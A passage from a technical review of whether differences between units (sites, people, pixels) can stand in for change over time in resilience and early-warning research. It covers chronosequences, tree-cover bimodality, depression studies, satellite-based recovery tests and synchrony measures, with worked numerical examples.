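A newer method fits a model to each site instead of looking for a universal shape. Pichon (2026), in *Reading the patterns*, uses a single black-and-white image of a site to estimate how close it is to desertification. The team fits a simple vegetation model to the image, then calculates how far one of the fitted parameters, p, lies from the critical value at which the model's vegetation disappears. They checked the method on simulated landscapes before applying it to drylands around the world. In slides on the same work, Donnet, a co-author, compares each site's distance from the threshold with the projected change in aridity. The sites most at risk are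 close to the threshold and face a large increase in aridity.

A snapshot alone cannot distinguish slow recovery from strong exchange between cells. A model can, because it assumes how plants spread and die, but the estimate then depends on that assumption. Donnet lists separate sizes for trees and grasses, and pressures such as grazing, as possible additions. Two sites with identical images but different grazing could therefore receive the same distance despite facing different risks. A proper test would compare the ranking with what later happens at the sites, but drylands change slowly.

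### Why firms do not form patches

Every version of this method starts with contact between neighbours. A cell on a vegetation grid has four or eight neighbours, which influence whether it stays green. A firm's neighbours could be its suppliers, customers or rivals, and each choice gives a different list. Two firms may also influence each other through a consultant they both hire or software they both buy, which no map of trade would show.

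An analyst could choose one network, such as supply links, and count connected groups of firms that have delegated a given task to AI. The groups would depend on how much delegation counts as "delegated" and on having nearly complete data. Bandara and colleagues found that a random 20% of units was enough to estimate the variance after baseline referencing, but the same sample would break up the patches. A random 20% of the cells in a fully vegetated grid looks like scattered plants at 20% cover, far below the 59% needed for cells to connect across the grid, so the largest patch would seem to disappear even though the landscape had not changed.

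Countries share borders, but there are only about 200 of them, so they would form at most a few dozen patches on a map. A precise exponent requires about 430. Companies and governments also adopt AI tools from suppliers that sell worldwide, so neighbouring countries may affect each other less than neighbouring dryland plants do.

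## When can differences between units stand in for change over time?

Firms may not form patches, but an analyst could still treat them as copies of one another or as previews of one another's future. Both approaches assume that a difference between two units on the same day is equivalent to a change in one unit over time. The two versions of this assumption, ergodicity and space-for-time substitution, require slightly different conditions.

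Ergodicity compares two averages. Let f be any quantity that depends on a unit's state, such as the state itself or its squared distance from the mean. The average of f for unit i over T dates is

(1/T) Σₜ f(xᵢ(t))

and the average across N units on a single date t is

(1/N) Σᵢ f(xᵢ(t))

A system is ergodic for a quantity f if the average of f over a time T in one unit and the average over N units on one date approach the same number as T and N grow, whichever unit and date the analyst picks. A system can be ergodic for one quantity and not for another. Suppose half of a set of lakes recover at rate λ = 1 and half at λ = 0.1, with the same usual state and noise strength σ = 1. The average state of any lake over time matches the average across lakes, but the variances differ. The variance over time is 0.5 for each lake in the first half and 5 for each lake in the second, while a snapshot of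 all the lakes gives 2.75, which is wrong for every lake.

Space-for-time substitution fits a curve across units on one date, y = g(x), where x is the pressure on a unit and y is its state. It predicts that a unit whose pressure moves from xᵢ to x′ will change by g(x′) − g(xᵢ). This can work despite some differences between units that violate ergodicity. If some lakes are always murkier for reasons unrelated to their nutrient load, the curve still gives the right average change, even though the variance across lakes is too large to stand in for one lake's variance over time. But a unit that moves to a new pressure must behave like the units already there.

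### Five conditions and how they fail

Both assumptions are safe if every unit follows the same law, conditions other than the pressure under study stay constant, the units are independent, they have had time to settle, and their history no longer matters. The lakes with two recovery rates violate the first condition. Each of the other conditions can also fail on its own.

If conditions change, a long record and a snapshot cover different periods. Suppose the algae in every lake increase by one unit a year for ten years. The trend alone gives the ten yearly values of any one lake a variance of 8.25. Measurements of all the lakes on one day in the tenth year include none of that variance, because algae have increased by the same amount in every lake.

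Extra units add little precision when they are not independent. If any two lakes have a correlation of 0.2 because they share the same weather, the average of 100 lakes is only as precise as the average of 4.8 independent ones, and adding more lakes can never raise that number above five. One lake measured over many years would give a better average, because its good and bad years cancel out.

Settling takes longest near a tipping point. If λ is 0.02 a month, lakes that start out identical need 17 months to develop half of their final variance. At λ = 0, the tipping point that an early warning is supposed to detect, they never settle and ergodicity breaks down. Each lake then follows a random walk. After 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, the variance across many such lakes is 100, but the expected variance within one lake's record of those steps is about 17.

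When a system has two stable states, its current state can depend on its history. Suppose lakes turn turbid when their nutrient load rises to 8 and become clear again only when it falls to 4. A lake with a load of 6 can then be in either state, depending on its past loads. A survey of lakes with loads between 4 and 8 would find a mixture, and the turbid share might grow steadily with the load. A curve fitted to that survey would be smooth, and it would predict gradual change for a clear lake that would actually turn turbid abruptly when its load reached 8.

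### A comparison that points the wrong way

Even when every unit responds to pressure in exactly the same way, a snapshot can give the wrong sign. Three units, A, B and C, have these values on two dates:

| Unit | First date (x, y) | Second date (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 6) | (2, 7) |
| B | (3, 4) | (4, 5) |
| C | (5, 2) | (6, 3) |

Within each unit, y rises by 1 when x rises by 1, but across units on either date, y is lower by 1 for each increase of 1 in x. A forecast based on the first snapshot would therefore have y in unit A fall from 6 to 4 as x rises from 1 to 3, whereas y will rise to 8 if A stays on its own path. Pooling all six readings doesn't help, since the fitted slope is still negative, at −0.83.

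The cause is a lasting difference between the units. All three follow y = x + c, but c is 5 for A, 1 for B and −3 for C. In general,

slope across units = slope within units + slope of c against x

Here c falls by 2 for each unit of x, so the slope across units is 1 − 2 = −1. A survey of 10,000 units with the same relation between c and x would still give −1, very precisely.

Subtracting each unit's first value removes c and leaves a change of 1 in x and 1 in y for every unit. These changes are consistent with the correct effect of x, but they would also arise if x had no effect and a common shock had raised every y by 1 between the two dates. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst needs units whose pressure changed by different amounts.

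### Dunes, ponds, glaciers and abandoned fields

Ecologists have used space-for-time substitution for more than a century to study succession, the gradual replacement of one plant community by another. A forest can take centuries to develop, so they compare sites of different ages, known together as a chronosequence. Johnson and Miyanishi (2008), in *Testing the assumptions of chronosequences in succession*, checked four classic textbook examples against evidence from other methods, such as pollen in sediment, tree rings and plots revisited for decades, and found that the inferred sequence was wrong in all four.

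On the sand dunes of Lake Michigan, differences between sites can be a poor guide to change over time. The youngest dunes lie nearest the water, and textbooks describe a succession from annual plants to grasses, cottonwoods, pines and finally oaks. But cottonwoods don't invade dunes that grass already covers. They germinate in damp hollows on the beach, and sand then builds up around them. A later researcher who dated the dunes found very different vegetation on dunes of the same age.

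Comparing sites of different ages at a single time can make the effects of an outside event look like ageing. In a row of ponds in the same region, the youngest had floating and underwater plants and the oldest, about 3,000 years old, had cattails, which suggested that ponds slowly fill with cattails. But pollen showed that cattails had arrived in the oldest ponds only in the last 150 years, after people disturbed the area, and that disturbance had affected the ponds differently.

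At Glacier Bay in Alaska, retreating ice exposed ground of different ages. Young sites had low plants, those of intermediate age had alder thickets, and the oldest had spruce and hemlock forest. Ecologists treated these sites as successive stages and concluded that alder prepared the soil for spruce. A spruce that grows up under alder has narrow rings at first and wider ones once it rises above the thicket. Trees at the younger sites had this pattern, but trees at the three oldest sites did not, so those forests had probably never passed through an alder stage. The sites differed in distance from seed as well as age. The oldest were 1.2 to 4 kilometres from old spruce forest when the ice left them, so spruce seeds reached them quickly. The younger ones were 7.5 to 34 kilometres away, and alder and willow, whose seeds travel further, got there first.

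On abandoned farmland, plants typical of later stages were often present from the first year but grew more slowly. In prairie fields, 32 years of surveys of the same plots found no orderly sequence of stages.

Johnson and Miyanishi point out that researchers usually justify a chronosequence by the similar soil or slope of its sites, but this similarity doesn't show that the sites have the same history. They also reject the defence that so many chronosequences cannot all be wrong, because repeating a faulty method does not correct it. Their review is convincing about these four cases, where several of the tests used the same locations as the original studies. It can't show how often the method fails, because it did not sample chronosequences at random. *The use of chronosequences in studies of ecological succession and soil development* (2010) takes a milder position, accepting that ecologists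 often misuse chronosequences but treating them as a necessary tool for studying slow processes.

### Testing places against years

Climate change ecologists use the same method. They relate where a species lives, or how well it grows, to the local climate, and use that relation to predict the effects of warming. Lovell, Collins and colleagues, in *Space-for-time substitutions in climate change ecology and evolution*, describe this approach as nearly universal in the field but find tests of it "strikingly scarce". Testing it requires data over both space and time, and researchers usually turn to space because they lack data over time.

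Fossil pollen shows both how plant communities differ between places and how they change over time. Blois, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Space can substitute for time in predicting climate-change effects on biodiversity*, used pollen records from eastern North America that reach back into the last ice age. They modelled how much the mix of plants differed between places with different climates, and separately how much it changed at the same places as the climate changed. Predictions from the spatial model were about 72% as accurate as those from the temporal model. The spatial model did poorly for the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years, when climate varied much less over time than between places. The researchers also had to select their data so that the climate ranges matched over space and time. The substitution therefore worked best for large climate changes, whose effects can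 outweigh the other differences between places.

Differences between places can predict the wrong direction of change over time, as they did for ponderosa pine. Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species’ response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, measured tree rings in 23 populations across the western United States. Trees in warmer places grew faster, but trees in a given place grew more slowly in warmer years. Rainfall didn't produce this reversal, since trees grew faster in wetter places and, weakly, in wetter years.

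The team fitted a model to tree rings from 1900 to 1982, when the climate was fairly stable, and used it to predict growth from 1982 to 2015. The relation between climate and growth across sites predicted an increase, but growth decreased, as the relation across years had predicted. At sites that had warmed by more than about 0.5 °C, the spatial forecast was negatively correlated with actual growth. Under a high-emissions scenario, the spatial relation predicts growth increases of up to 300% by 2100, while the temporal one predicts declines in most populations.

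*Reconsidering space-for-time substitution in climate change ecology* (Evans, Adler and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's errors to two hidden assumptions. The first is that climate alone causes the spatial pattern, or that its correlation with other causes will not change. The second is that the response keeps pace with the climate. Tree populations in warm places have had time to adapt, but those in a cold place that suddenly warms have not. The spatial forecast may still prove right much later, once better-adapted trees have evolved or arrived, but until then the forest loses growth. The reliability of the substitution therefore depends partly on how far ahead the forecast looks.

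Lovell and colleagues note that if today's populations already lag behind recent warming, the spatial curve underestimates how far they will eventually change. Ecologists can separate fast from slow responses by growing plants from several places in one shared garden. Differences that disappear there were quick reactions to local conditions, and those that persist are mostly genetic. Without an experiment, a good fit across places does not identify the cause, because different processes can produce the same spatial pattern.

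Differences between sites have generally stood in better for change over time when the response is quick. In *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, Banet and Trexler (2013) predicted how the bluefin killifish, a small, short-lived fish, responds when the Florida Everglades marsh dries out. Models based on differences between sites did about as well as models based on change over time, and sometimes better, as long as the forecast stayed within conditions already observed. Comparing their results with other studies, they suggest that the substitution works best where sites are well connected, have similar species and respond with little lag. *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* reports that the two approaches also agree for the timing of seasonal events, another quick response, in long-term European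 data.

Connected marshes share fish and water, which makes them more alike. This improves the forecast for an average marsh but reduces the number of independent units behind it. An analyst using snapshots has to decide whether differences between marshes or dependence among them is the worse problem, and the answer depends on whether the aim is to read a trend or to estimate a variance.

Comparing German grasslands with one another gave the right direction of change over time but would have overstated its size within a decade. Neuenkamp and Saiz (2025), in *Space-for-time substitution can predict grassland biodiversity dynamics*, report on 150 grasslands surveyed from 2008 to 2018. More intensive farming was associated with fewer plant and arthropod species, both between grasslands and within them over time, but the effect over time was smaller. Neuenkamp and Saiz suggest that this is because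 farming changed less over the 11 years than it differed between grasslands, and because some losses take longer to appear.

Other results are harder to sort by speed. *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations* covers 39 species of mountain birds in northern Europe from 1996 to 2018. Climate's effects over space and over time differed in direction, both between species and within the same species. *Unravelling insect declines*, which reviews the method for insects, describes the evidence on the method's assumptions as mixed. None of these tests involved a tipping point, where a unit's state can also depend on its history.

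### Two peaks in tropical tree cover

Tropical places with the same climate can be either forest or savanna, depending on their history, with little in between. Researchers have used this pattern as evidence that the two states may both be stable in that climate. In *Global Resilience of Tropical Forest and Savanna to Critical Transitions*, Hirota and colleagues (2011) analysed tree cover in Africa, Australia and South America. They concluded that forest, savanna and a treeless state are distinct stable states, and found that the resilience of each depended on rainfall in the same way on all three continents.

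The method, potential analysis, turns a histogram of tree cover into the well from the first section. Suppose the cover x of one pixel follows dx = −U′(x) dt + σ dW, where U(x) is the height of the ground in the picture of the ball in the well. Over a very long time, the share of time that the pixel spends near x is p(x), which is proportional to exp(−2U(x)/σ²). Turning this around gives, apart from a constant,

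U(x) = −(σ²/2) ln p(x)

In the potential landscape, common values of tree cover become valleys and rare ones become hills. Suppose that in a histogram of tree cover at a given rainfall, the tallest savanna bar holds 12% of pixels, the tallest forest bar holds 8%, and the lowest bar between them holds 2%. In units of σ²/2, the hill is then ln(12/2) = 1.8 above the savanna valley and ln(8/2) = 1.4 above the forest valley, so savanna would be the more resilient state at that rainfall. Repeating this at every level of rainfall shows where each valley disappears, which gives an estimate of its tipping point from a single map.

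The calculation assumes ergodicity. It needs p(x) to be the distribution of one pixel over a very long time, but estimates it from many pixels at about the same time. The two distributions match only if pixels have crossed between forest and savanna often enough that their starting state no longer affects their current one. If both states are very stable, crossings are rare, and the heights of the peaks in p(x) partly reflect how much forest there was in the past. The existence of two valleys is therefore a safer conclusion than their relative depth.

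Two peaks in a histogram of tree cover do not prove that there are two stable states. If poor soils support 20% cover and rich soils 80%, the histogram has two peaks although each pixel has only one possible state. Sorting pixels by annual rainfall does not correct for differences in soil, or for whether the rain falls in one short season or all year. Dakos and colleagues warn that seasonality can make an externally forced state look like a stable one.

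The main reply to these objections is that fire can sustain either savanna or forest under the same climate. Where annual rainfall is between 1,000 and 2,500 millimetres and the dry season is shorter than seven months, the distribution of tree cover has two peaks, and among climate, soil and fire, only fire distinguishes savanna from forest. Grass burns easily and fire kills young trees, which keeps the land open. Once trees close the canopy, they shade out the grass and fires become rare. However, a map of fires and trees shows only that the two are correlated. If people burn some areas and not others for reasons unrelated to tree cover, fire is an outside pressure, and the two peaks reflect two fire regimes instead of two stable states. A better test would be to keep fire out of a savanna for decades and then let it return, because the trees should persist if the forest can sustain itself.

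The satellite data can also create false peaks. The usual tree-cover product estimates cover with a regression tree, an algorithm that splits pixels into groups using yes-or-no questions about their colour. With only one question, pixels whose true cover was spread evenly from 0 to 100% would split at 50%, and each half would be assigned its average, 25% or 75%. The map would then show two sharp peaks that do not exist on the ground. The real product uses many more questions and then adjusts the results, so the distortion is far smaller, but it can still make some values of cover too rare and others too common. Hanan and colleagues raised this objection in 2014. Field measurements also show two peaks, so this distortion is unlikely to explain them entirely.

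### One person and many people

Psychologists face the same problem when they study many people once and draw conclusions about what happens within a person. In a standard example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes because they have more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. The numbers for A, B and C follow the same pattern, with c corresponding to practice.

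In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in a manifesto that this problem undermines much of his field. Most psychological statistics describe variation between people, while most theories and treatments concern variation within a person. By the ergodic theorems, the two kinds of variation match only if every person follows the same model and the model's mean, variance and correlations over time stay constant. Learning and development break the second condition by definition. Molenaar concluded that psychologists should study each person as a system over time, then generalise from many such studies.

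Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) measured the error that comes from using differences between people in place of change within a person. They used six studies that had collected repeated measurements from each participant, and matched the number of people to the number of measurements per person so that neither the group nor the individual estimates had an advantage in precision. Group and individual averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. The group figures may be good enough for a policy that concerns the average person, but they make individuals look more predictable than they are. This matters here because most early-warning indicators depend much more on variance and correlation than on averages.

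Research on depression has tested this directly. In 2014 van de Leemput, Wichers and colleagues proposed that a tipping point can separate a healthy state from a depressed one. If so, a person close to the tipping point should recover more slowly from small emotional upsets. They used ratings of feelings such as cheerfulness and sadness, which several hundred people from the general population and a smaller group of patients with depression had made several times a day for about a week. Among people whose symptoms later changed more, emotions carried over more strongly from one rating to the next, varied more and were more closely correlated with one another. This held both for people who became more depressed and for patients who recovered.

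The records were short, so the researchers compared different people instead of following each person up to a shift. But the theory is about a rise in one person's φ, the correlation between successive readings. Suppose one person's φ is always 0.5 and another's is always 0.3. The first may be more prone to depression because of temperament, yet be no closer to a tipping point than a year earlier. A survey of such people would find that high φ predicts depression, even though nobody's recovery had slowed. Bos and de Jonge made this objection in a published reply the same year, calling critical slowing down in depression a great idea that still lacked empirical proof.

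A week of ratings also gives a poor estimate of φ for any one person, since about 50 readings cannot reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. The group comparison averages over hundreds of people, so it can detect a small difference between groups that would be useless for warning an individual.

Later studies followed people through the change. In 2016 Wichers, Groot and colleagues reported on a man with a history of depression who rated his mood up to ten times a day for 239 days, while he gradually came off his antidepressant. Before he relapsed, his emotions became more variable and carried over more strongly from one rating to the next, as the theory predicts. This was the right kind of evidence, but it came from a single person. When researchers repeated the approach with groups of patients, φ rose in some before a relapse or a sudden improvement, but others shifted without a rise, and φ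 also rose in some whose symptoms did not shift. These studies needed months of daily ratings from each patient, the kind of record that comparing people was supposed to make unnecessary.

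## Do resilience indicators match measured recovery?

The mood studies compared φ with later symptoms, not with how quickly people recovered from an upset. Satellites make that comparison possible for vegetation because they have recorded the same land for decades, during which droughts, fires and storms have damaged plants in thousands of places. Researchers can time the recovery from each event and compare it with the rate implied by ordinary fluctuations before it.

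### Two ways to infer one rate

Suppose a drought lowers the vegetation reading of one pixel by 0.20, and the shortfall over the next three months is 0.12, 0.072 and 0.043. Each month leaves 60% of the previous shortfall, so

λ = −ln 0.6 = 0.51 a month

and the return time, 1/λ, is about two months. This is the measured rate. Real readings never follow the curve exactly, so the analyst fits x(t) = x₀ exp(−λt) to them and checks how well it fits. Dakos and colleagues point out that timing a return takes a well-defined disturbance and a clear idea of when the system is back to normal, and the real world does not always supply either.

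The inferred rate comes from the readings before the drought. The analyst removes the seasons and any long trend, then uses one of two formulas, both of which rearrange results from the first section:

λ = −ln φ / Δt

λ = σ² / (2 × variance)

If monthly readings have a φ of 0.6, the formula with φ gives 0.51 a month, which matches the recovery in the example. The formula with the variance also needs σ, the strength of the random knocks, which the analyst has to estimate from the same readings. If the readings have a variance of 1, each one predicts 36% of the variance of the next (φ²), and the month's knocks account for the other 64%. Those knocks have partly faded by the time of the reading, so σ² must be larger than 0.64. Correcting for the fading gives a σ² of 1.02, and λ is 1.02/2, or 0.51 again.

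The inferred and measured recovery rates may not agree in real vegetation. The formulas describe small deviations, but recovery can be timed clearly only after large losses. In the approximation for a fold used earlier, a pixel pushed halfway to the rim of its well at first recovers at only half the rate λ. Large losses may also involve a different kind of damage, since leaves that wilt in a dry month return with the rain, while burnt trees have to regrow.

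### Eleven thousand recoveries

A global test in 2022 used vegetation optical depth, which measures how strongly plants weaken microwave radiation and so reflects the amount of leaf and wood. The record ran from 1992 to 2017, with two readings a month for pixels about 25 kilometres wide. The test excluded pixels with signs of farming or building.

The researchers looked for abrupt drops by comparing the two halves of a moving nine-month window, and kept the most extreme 1% of changes in each pixel. They then fitted an exponential to the five years after each drop. They counted a recovery only if the vegetation readings before and after it were similar, to exclude cases such as forest turning into grassland. This left 11,538 recoveries at 10,620 locations. For the comparison, they computed φ and the variance over the five years before each disturbance.

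Both relations had the predicted shape. Where recovery was slower, φ and the variance were both higher, and the variance rose roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The match was closest for recoveries that fit an exponential curve well, so errors in timing the recovery probably explain part of the scatter. But rates inferred from φ were mostly too low, and those inferred from the variance were mostly too high. The researchers therefore advise converting the indicators into rates with curves fitted to the data instead of the theoretical formulas.

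This agreement is between the medians of large groups of pixels. The φ of a single pixel is much less certain. Five years of readings is 120 values, so by the formula in the first section a φ of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.07. Two standard errors either way give a φ from 0.45 to 0.75 and an inferred recovery rate from 0.79 down to 0.29 per reading, so one pixel can easily look twice as resilient as another by chance.

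The link between inferred and measured rates was much weaker when the researchers repeated the test with NDVI, an index of greenness. Their likely explanation is that greenness returns soon after a fire even if grass has replaced the trees, whereas optical depth stays low until the stems and leaves are back.

After confirming the relation for optical depth, the researchers used φ and the variance to map trends. They counted a pixel as losing resilience if either indicator rose significantly and the other did not fall significantly.

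| Period | Losing resilience | Gaining resilience | Indicators in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2017 | 54.2% | 41.6% | about 4% |
| 1992–2004 | 28.2% | 37.9% | 33.8% |
| 2004–2017 | 59.4% | 33.8% | 6.8% |

The percentages cover only pixels with at least one significant trend. Losses barely outnumber gains over the whole period, but this total doesn't show that the tropics switched from gains in the 1990s to losses after about 2000. The researchers warn that a climate swing lasting several decades could have caused the recent losses, in which case the trend might reverse again.

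### Trouble in dense forest

Smith and Boers (2023), two of the three researchers behind the 2022 test, tested five other vegetation measures in *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density*, all from one type of satellite instrument, MODIS. This time they did not use measured recoveries. They reasoned that if the theory applies to a pixel, the rates inferred from φ and from the variance should agree, so disagreement marks an unreliable estimate.

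For greenness in closed shrubland, the two inferred rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 10,000 pixels. In evergreen broadleaf forest, which holds about eight times as much biomass, the correlation was 0.22. Across much of the tropics φ was negative, so the formula, which takes its logarithm, gives no answer. On the world map of greenness trends, 34% of the land analysed was losing resilience, 22% was gaining it, and 45% had undefined or inconsistent estimates. The estimates were worst in dense tropical and boreal forests, where many researchers fear a large-scale collapse. One reason is that greenness saturates, so extra leaves hardly change it once a canopy has closed.

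Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026), including Boers and Smith, show in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators* that the check is flawed. The flaw is visible in the worked example, where the estimate of σ depended on φ. In a long record without gaps, the two formulas give the same answer whatever process produced the data. In a shorter one, the size of the first reading accounts for most of the difference between them. Even series of random numbers, which have no resilience to measure, show the same dependence, so agreement between the two rates is not evidence that either is right.

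Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement in dense forest more to missing data than to ecology. Clouds hide rainforests from optical sensors, and an earlier version of the study, *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025), reports that 66% of readings are missing in evergreen broadleaf forest and 1.6% in closed shrubland. Estimating φ requires pairs of successive readings, so if gaps fall at random, losing 66% of the readings leaves 12% of the pairs. Liu and colleagues simulated vegetation that recovered at the same speed everywhere, deleted the share of readings missing from each type of land cover, and reproduced most of the pattern that Smith and Boers had linked to biomass.

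The practical warning about rainforests still holds despite this criticism, because an estimate from so few pairs is poor. Liu and colleagues also identify a problem that averaging over more pixels cannot fix. A stray reading, for example from a cloud that the processing missed, resembles neither the reading before it nor the one after it. This lowers φ and makes the forest look more resilient than it is. Stray readings are more extreme in evergreen forest than in shrubland, so a warning for a rainforest could come late. Liu and colleagues recommend a better test, which is to compare the indicators with measured recovery from large disturbances, as the 2022 study did.

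Smith, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, avoid some of these problems by estimating λ in one step. They regress the change between two readings on the state at the first, and include seasonality and the trend in the same regression. In the monthly example, 40% of a deviation disappears by the next reading, so the slope is −0.4, which converts to a continuous rate of −ln(1 − 0.4), or 0.51. The method works with gaps and unevenly spaced readings. In MODIS data, the estimated λ tends to be slightly lower globally in 2013–2025 than in 2001–2012, and this tendency is stronger where neighbouring pixels agree. Earlier studies using optical depth had reported a loss of resilience in the Amazon, but the researchers could neither confirm nor refute it, which they attribute to clouds and saturation in their data.

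### A new satellite can look like a weaker forest

Optical depth matched measured recovery best, but its long record combines data from several satellites. Suppose the vegetation in a pixel has a constant true variance of 1 and a constant true month-to-month autocorrelation (φ) of 0.6. Measurement error raises the measured variance and, because it does not carry over from one month to the next, lowers the measured φ. If a new sensor halves the error variance, the measured variance falls and the measured φ rises.

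| | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the measurement error | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the readings | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| φ of the readings | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Inferred λ per month | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The inferred rate falls by 20%, from 0.92 to 0.73, although the forest is the same, and both values are well above the true 0.51. The error is visible in the raw statistics, because slower recovery should raise φ and the variance together, but here φ rises while the variance falls. Comparing the two formulas would not reveal it, because both give the same two rates.

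In *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023) simulated vegetation with constant resilience, measured by a changing mix of five sensors modelled on the real optical-depth record. The changing sensors alone made the median φ and median variance of 1,000 simulated pixels move in opposite directions over time. The worldwide medians from the real satellites did the same, and the simulated curves resembled them, particularly when the simulated sensors were noisy.

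Averaging over more pixels makes this problem worse, because it cancels random differences between pixels but not a change of sensor, which affects every pixel at once. In the table, φ shifts by 0.08, which is less than the standard error of about 0.12 for one pixel with five years of monthly readings. The average of 10,000 independent pixels would have a standard error of about 0.001, so the same shift would look like overwhelming evidence of lost resilience.

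In most individual pixels, φ and the variance rose and fell together, so Smith and colleagues consider trends in single pixels reliable and trends in regional or global averages doubtful. They also doubt some of the averaged graphs from the 2022 study. The 2022 team had already looked for steps in the indicators when satellites joined or left the record and found none. They also found that resilience losses continued from 2002 to 2009, when the set of satellites stayed the same.

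Averaging a region's vegetation readings before computing φ reduces the bias if the region behaves as a unit. Subtracting the worldwide average from every pixel is riskier because it could also remove a real worldwide loss of resilience. Smith and colleagues prefer records from a single sensor wherever they exist.

### Checks that do not depend on one satellite

In an early test in 2016, Verbesselt, Umlauf and colleagues compared tropical forests along rainfall gradients. They found that φ was higher in drier forests, as expected if those forests are closer to the point where savanna replaces them. But wetter forests are also usually cloudier, and stray readings from clouds lower φ. Some of the difference in φ could therefore appear even if all the forests recovered at the same speed.

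Field measurements give more independent support. *Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon* compares φ from Landsat satellites with the hydraulic safety margin of trees on the ground, which measures how much drought they can take before their water supply fails. Forests with a wider margin had a lower φ, as theory predicts. The margin explained up to 57% of the differences in φ between forests, and up to 83% when combined with the local water deficit. These are the best figures, and the relation depended on the vegetation index, how often the satellite took readings and the length of the window. The reported p-value of 0.0116 implies only about ten data points if it comes from a simple regression, so a few unusual sites could change the result.

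The most direct evidence comes from tidal marshes. Van Belzen and colleagues (2017) used series of aerial photographs to time how long bare patches in European marshes took to grow back. Recovery took longer where the tide flooded the marsh more heavily, the stress that eventually turns marsh into mudflat. Transplant experiments in European and North American marshes showed the same slowing. The researchers concluded that timing recovery directly is more powerful than relying on indirect signs such as spatial variance and autocorrelation. They could time recovery because marsh plants regrow within a few years and bare patches are easy to see from the air. However, they compared wetter places with drier ones, rather than the same place before and after the sea rose.

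### Slower than its neighbours, slower than before, or about to collapse

A high φ could mean that a pixel recovers more slowly than other pixels, that it recovers more slowly than it used to, or that it will soon collapse, and each interpretation needs different evidence.

There is good evidence that groups of pixels with a higher φ recover more slowly, at least for optical depth. But the 2022 comparison pooled all kinds of vegetation, and grass grows back faster than trees, so φ might distinguish grassland from forest without distinguishing a healthy forest from a stressed one. The marsh and Amazon studies help because they compare similar vegetation under different amounts of stress, but they cover far fewer places.

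Showing that φ tracks change within one pixel would require at least two measured recoveries there, some years apart. In the 2022 study, at most 918 locations had more than one recovery, and the researchers judged recoveries too sparse to measure change over time. Their trend maps therefore rely on φ and the variance alone. In using them, the researchers assume that a relation found between places also holds within each place, the same inference from many units to one that caused problems in the last section. That inference has held in experiments on yeast and a few lakes, where researchers controlled the pressure.

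The locations with repeated disturbances could be used to test whether φ rose on average in the pixels whose measured recovery had slowed. With 120 readings in each window, a rise in φ from 0.6 to 0.7 is only about one standard error for a single pixel, but averaging over 900 independent pixels would reduce the standard error to about 0.003. The same drought often affects neighbouring pixels, so the true standard error would be larger, but still much smaller than the 0.1 rise.

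None of the recovery comparisons shows that a rise in φ foretells collapse. The 2022 test could not, because it kept only pixels that returned to their earlier state. *Emerging signals of declining forest resilience under climate change* (2022) reports that about 23% of forests have already reached a tipping point beyond which resilience is extremely low. Very low resilience is not an observed collapse, so confirming the claim would mean listing those forests now and checking in later decades whether they collapse more often than the rest. *The H-IAR Model for Irregular Multispectral Time Series* (2026) is more cautious. It maps how long deviations last across several wavelengths of light at once, and states that their slow fading alone cannot diagnose stress, degradation or closeness to a critical transition.

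Greenland ice records a series of known abrupt climate shifts, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Earlier work on one ice core had found signs of slowing down before these events. Smith and colleagues applied their 2026 regression method to the raw data from that core, allowing for errors in both the measurements and the dates, and found the evidence for a warning inconclusive.

### What made the comparison possible

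The global test needed thousands of locations because large disturbances are rare. An average location supplied about one usable recovery in 26 years, too few to draw a curve, but more than 10,000 locations together supplied recoveries at a wide range of speeds. The disturbances also had different causes and happened at different times, so the result did not depend on how vegetation responded to one unusual drought. A comparable test on firms that use AI would need many separate interruptions rather than one outage that affected them all.

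The units were comparable because the same instrument covered all of them and its readings were processed in the same way. A difference in φ between Siberia and Brazil therefore did not simply reflect different monitoring programmes.

Finally, recovery has to be measured independently enough that the result could contradict the indicator. The MODIS check fell short because its two formulas were linked. The 2022 test estimated φ from data before each disturbance and the recovery rate from data after it, so the theory could have failed the test. The two estimates were still not fully independent because they came from the same satellites, and noisy readings at a pixel distort both φ and the estimated timing of recovery. Only measurements on the ground, as in the marshes, remove that link.

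## Is it a warning when units begin to move together?

The vegetation studies estimated recovery one pixel at a time, but a panel also shows how closely units rise and fall together, which ecologists call synchrony. In a system of coupled units, synchrony should increase as recovery slows, so researchers have proposed it as a separate warning. But units also move together when one outside event affects all of them, and larger such events can raise synchrony as much as an approaching tipping point does.

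### Why slow recovery makes units move together

Exchange or imitation between coupled units soon evens out their differences. But the deviations they share last longer as recovery slows, so these come to dominate the variation. In the earlier example of two coupled units, this raised the correlation from 0.5 to 0.83.

The simplest measure of synchrony is the mean pairwise correlation. An analyst computes the correlation over time, rᵢⱼ, between every two of the N units and averages the results:

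r̄ = 2/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ<ⱼ rᵢⱼ

Other measures start from the covariance matrix, which has one row and one column for each unit. Its diagonal holds each unit's variance over time, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs of units. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the greatest variance that a weighted sum of the units' deviations can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. The weights that produce this variance form the eigenvector, and they show how strongly each unit takes part in the movement. Dividing the eigenvalue by the sum of all the units' variances gives its share of total variance.

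If all N units have variance v and every pair has correlation r, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is v(1 + (N − 1)r), and its share of the total variance is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For 100 units, a rise in r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises that share from 21% to 51%. These measures need many readings of the same units, so they suit panel data rather than a single snapshot.

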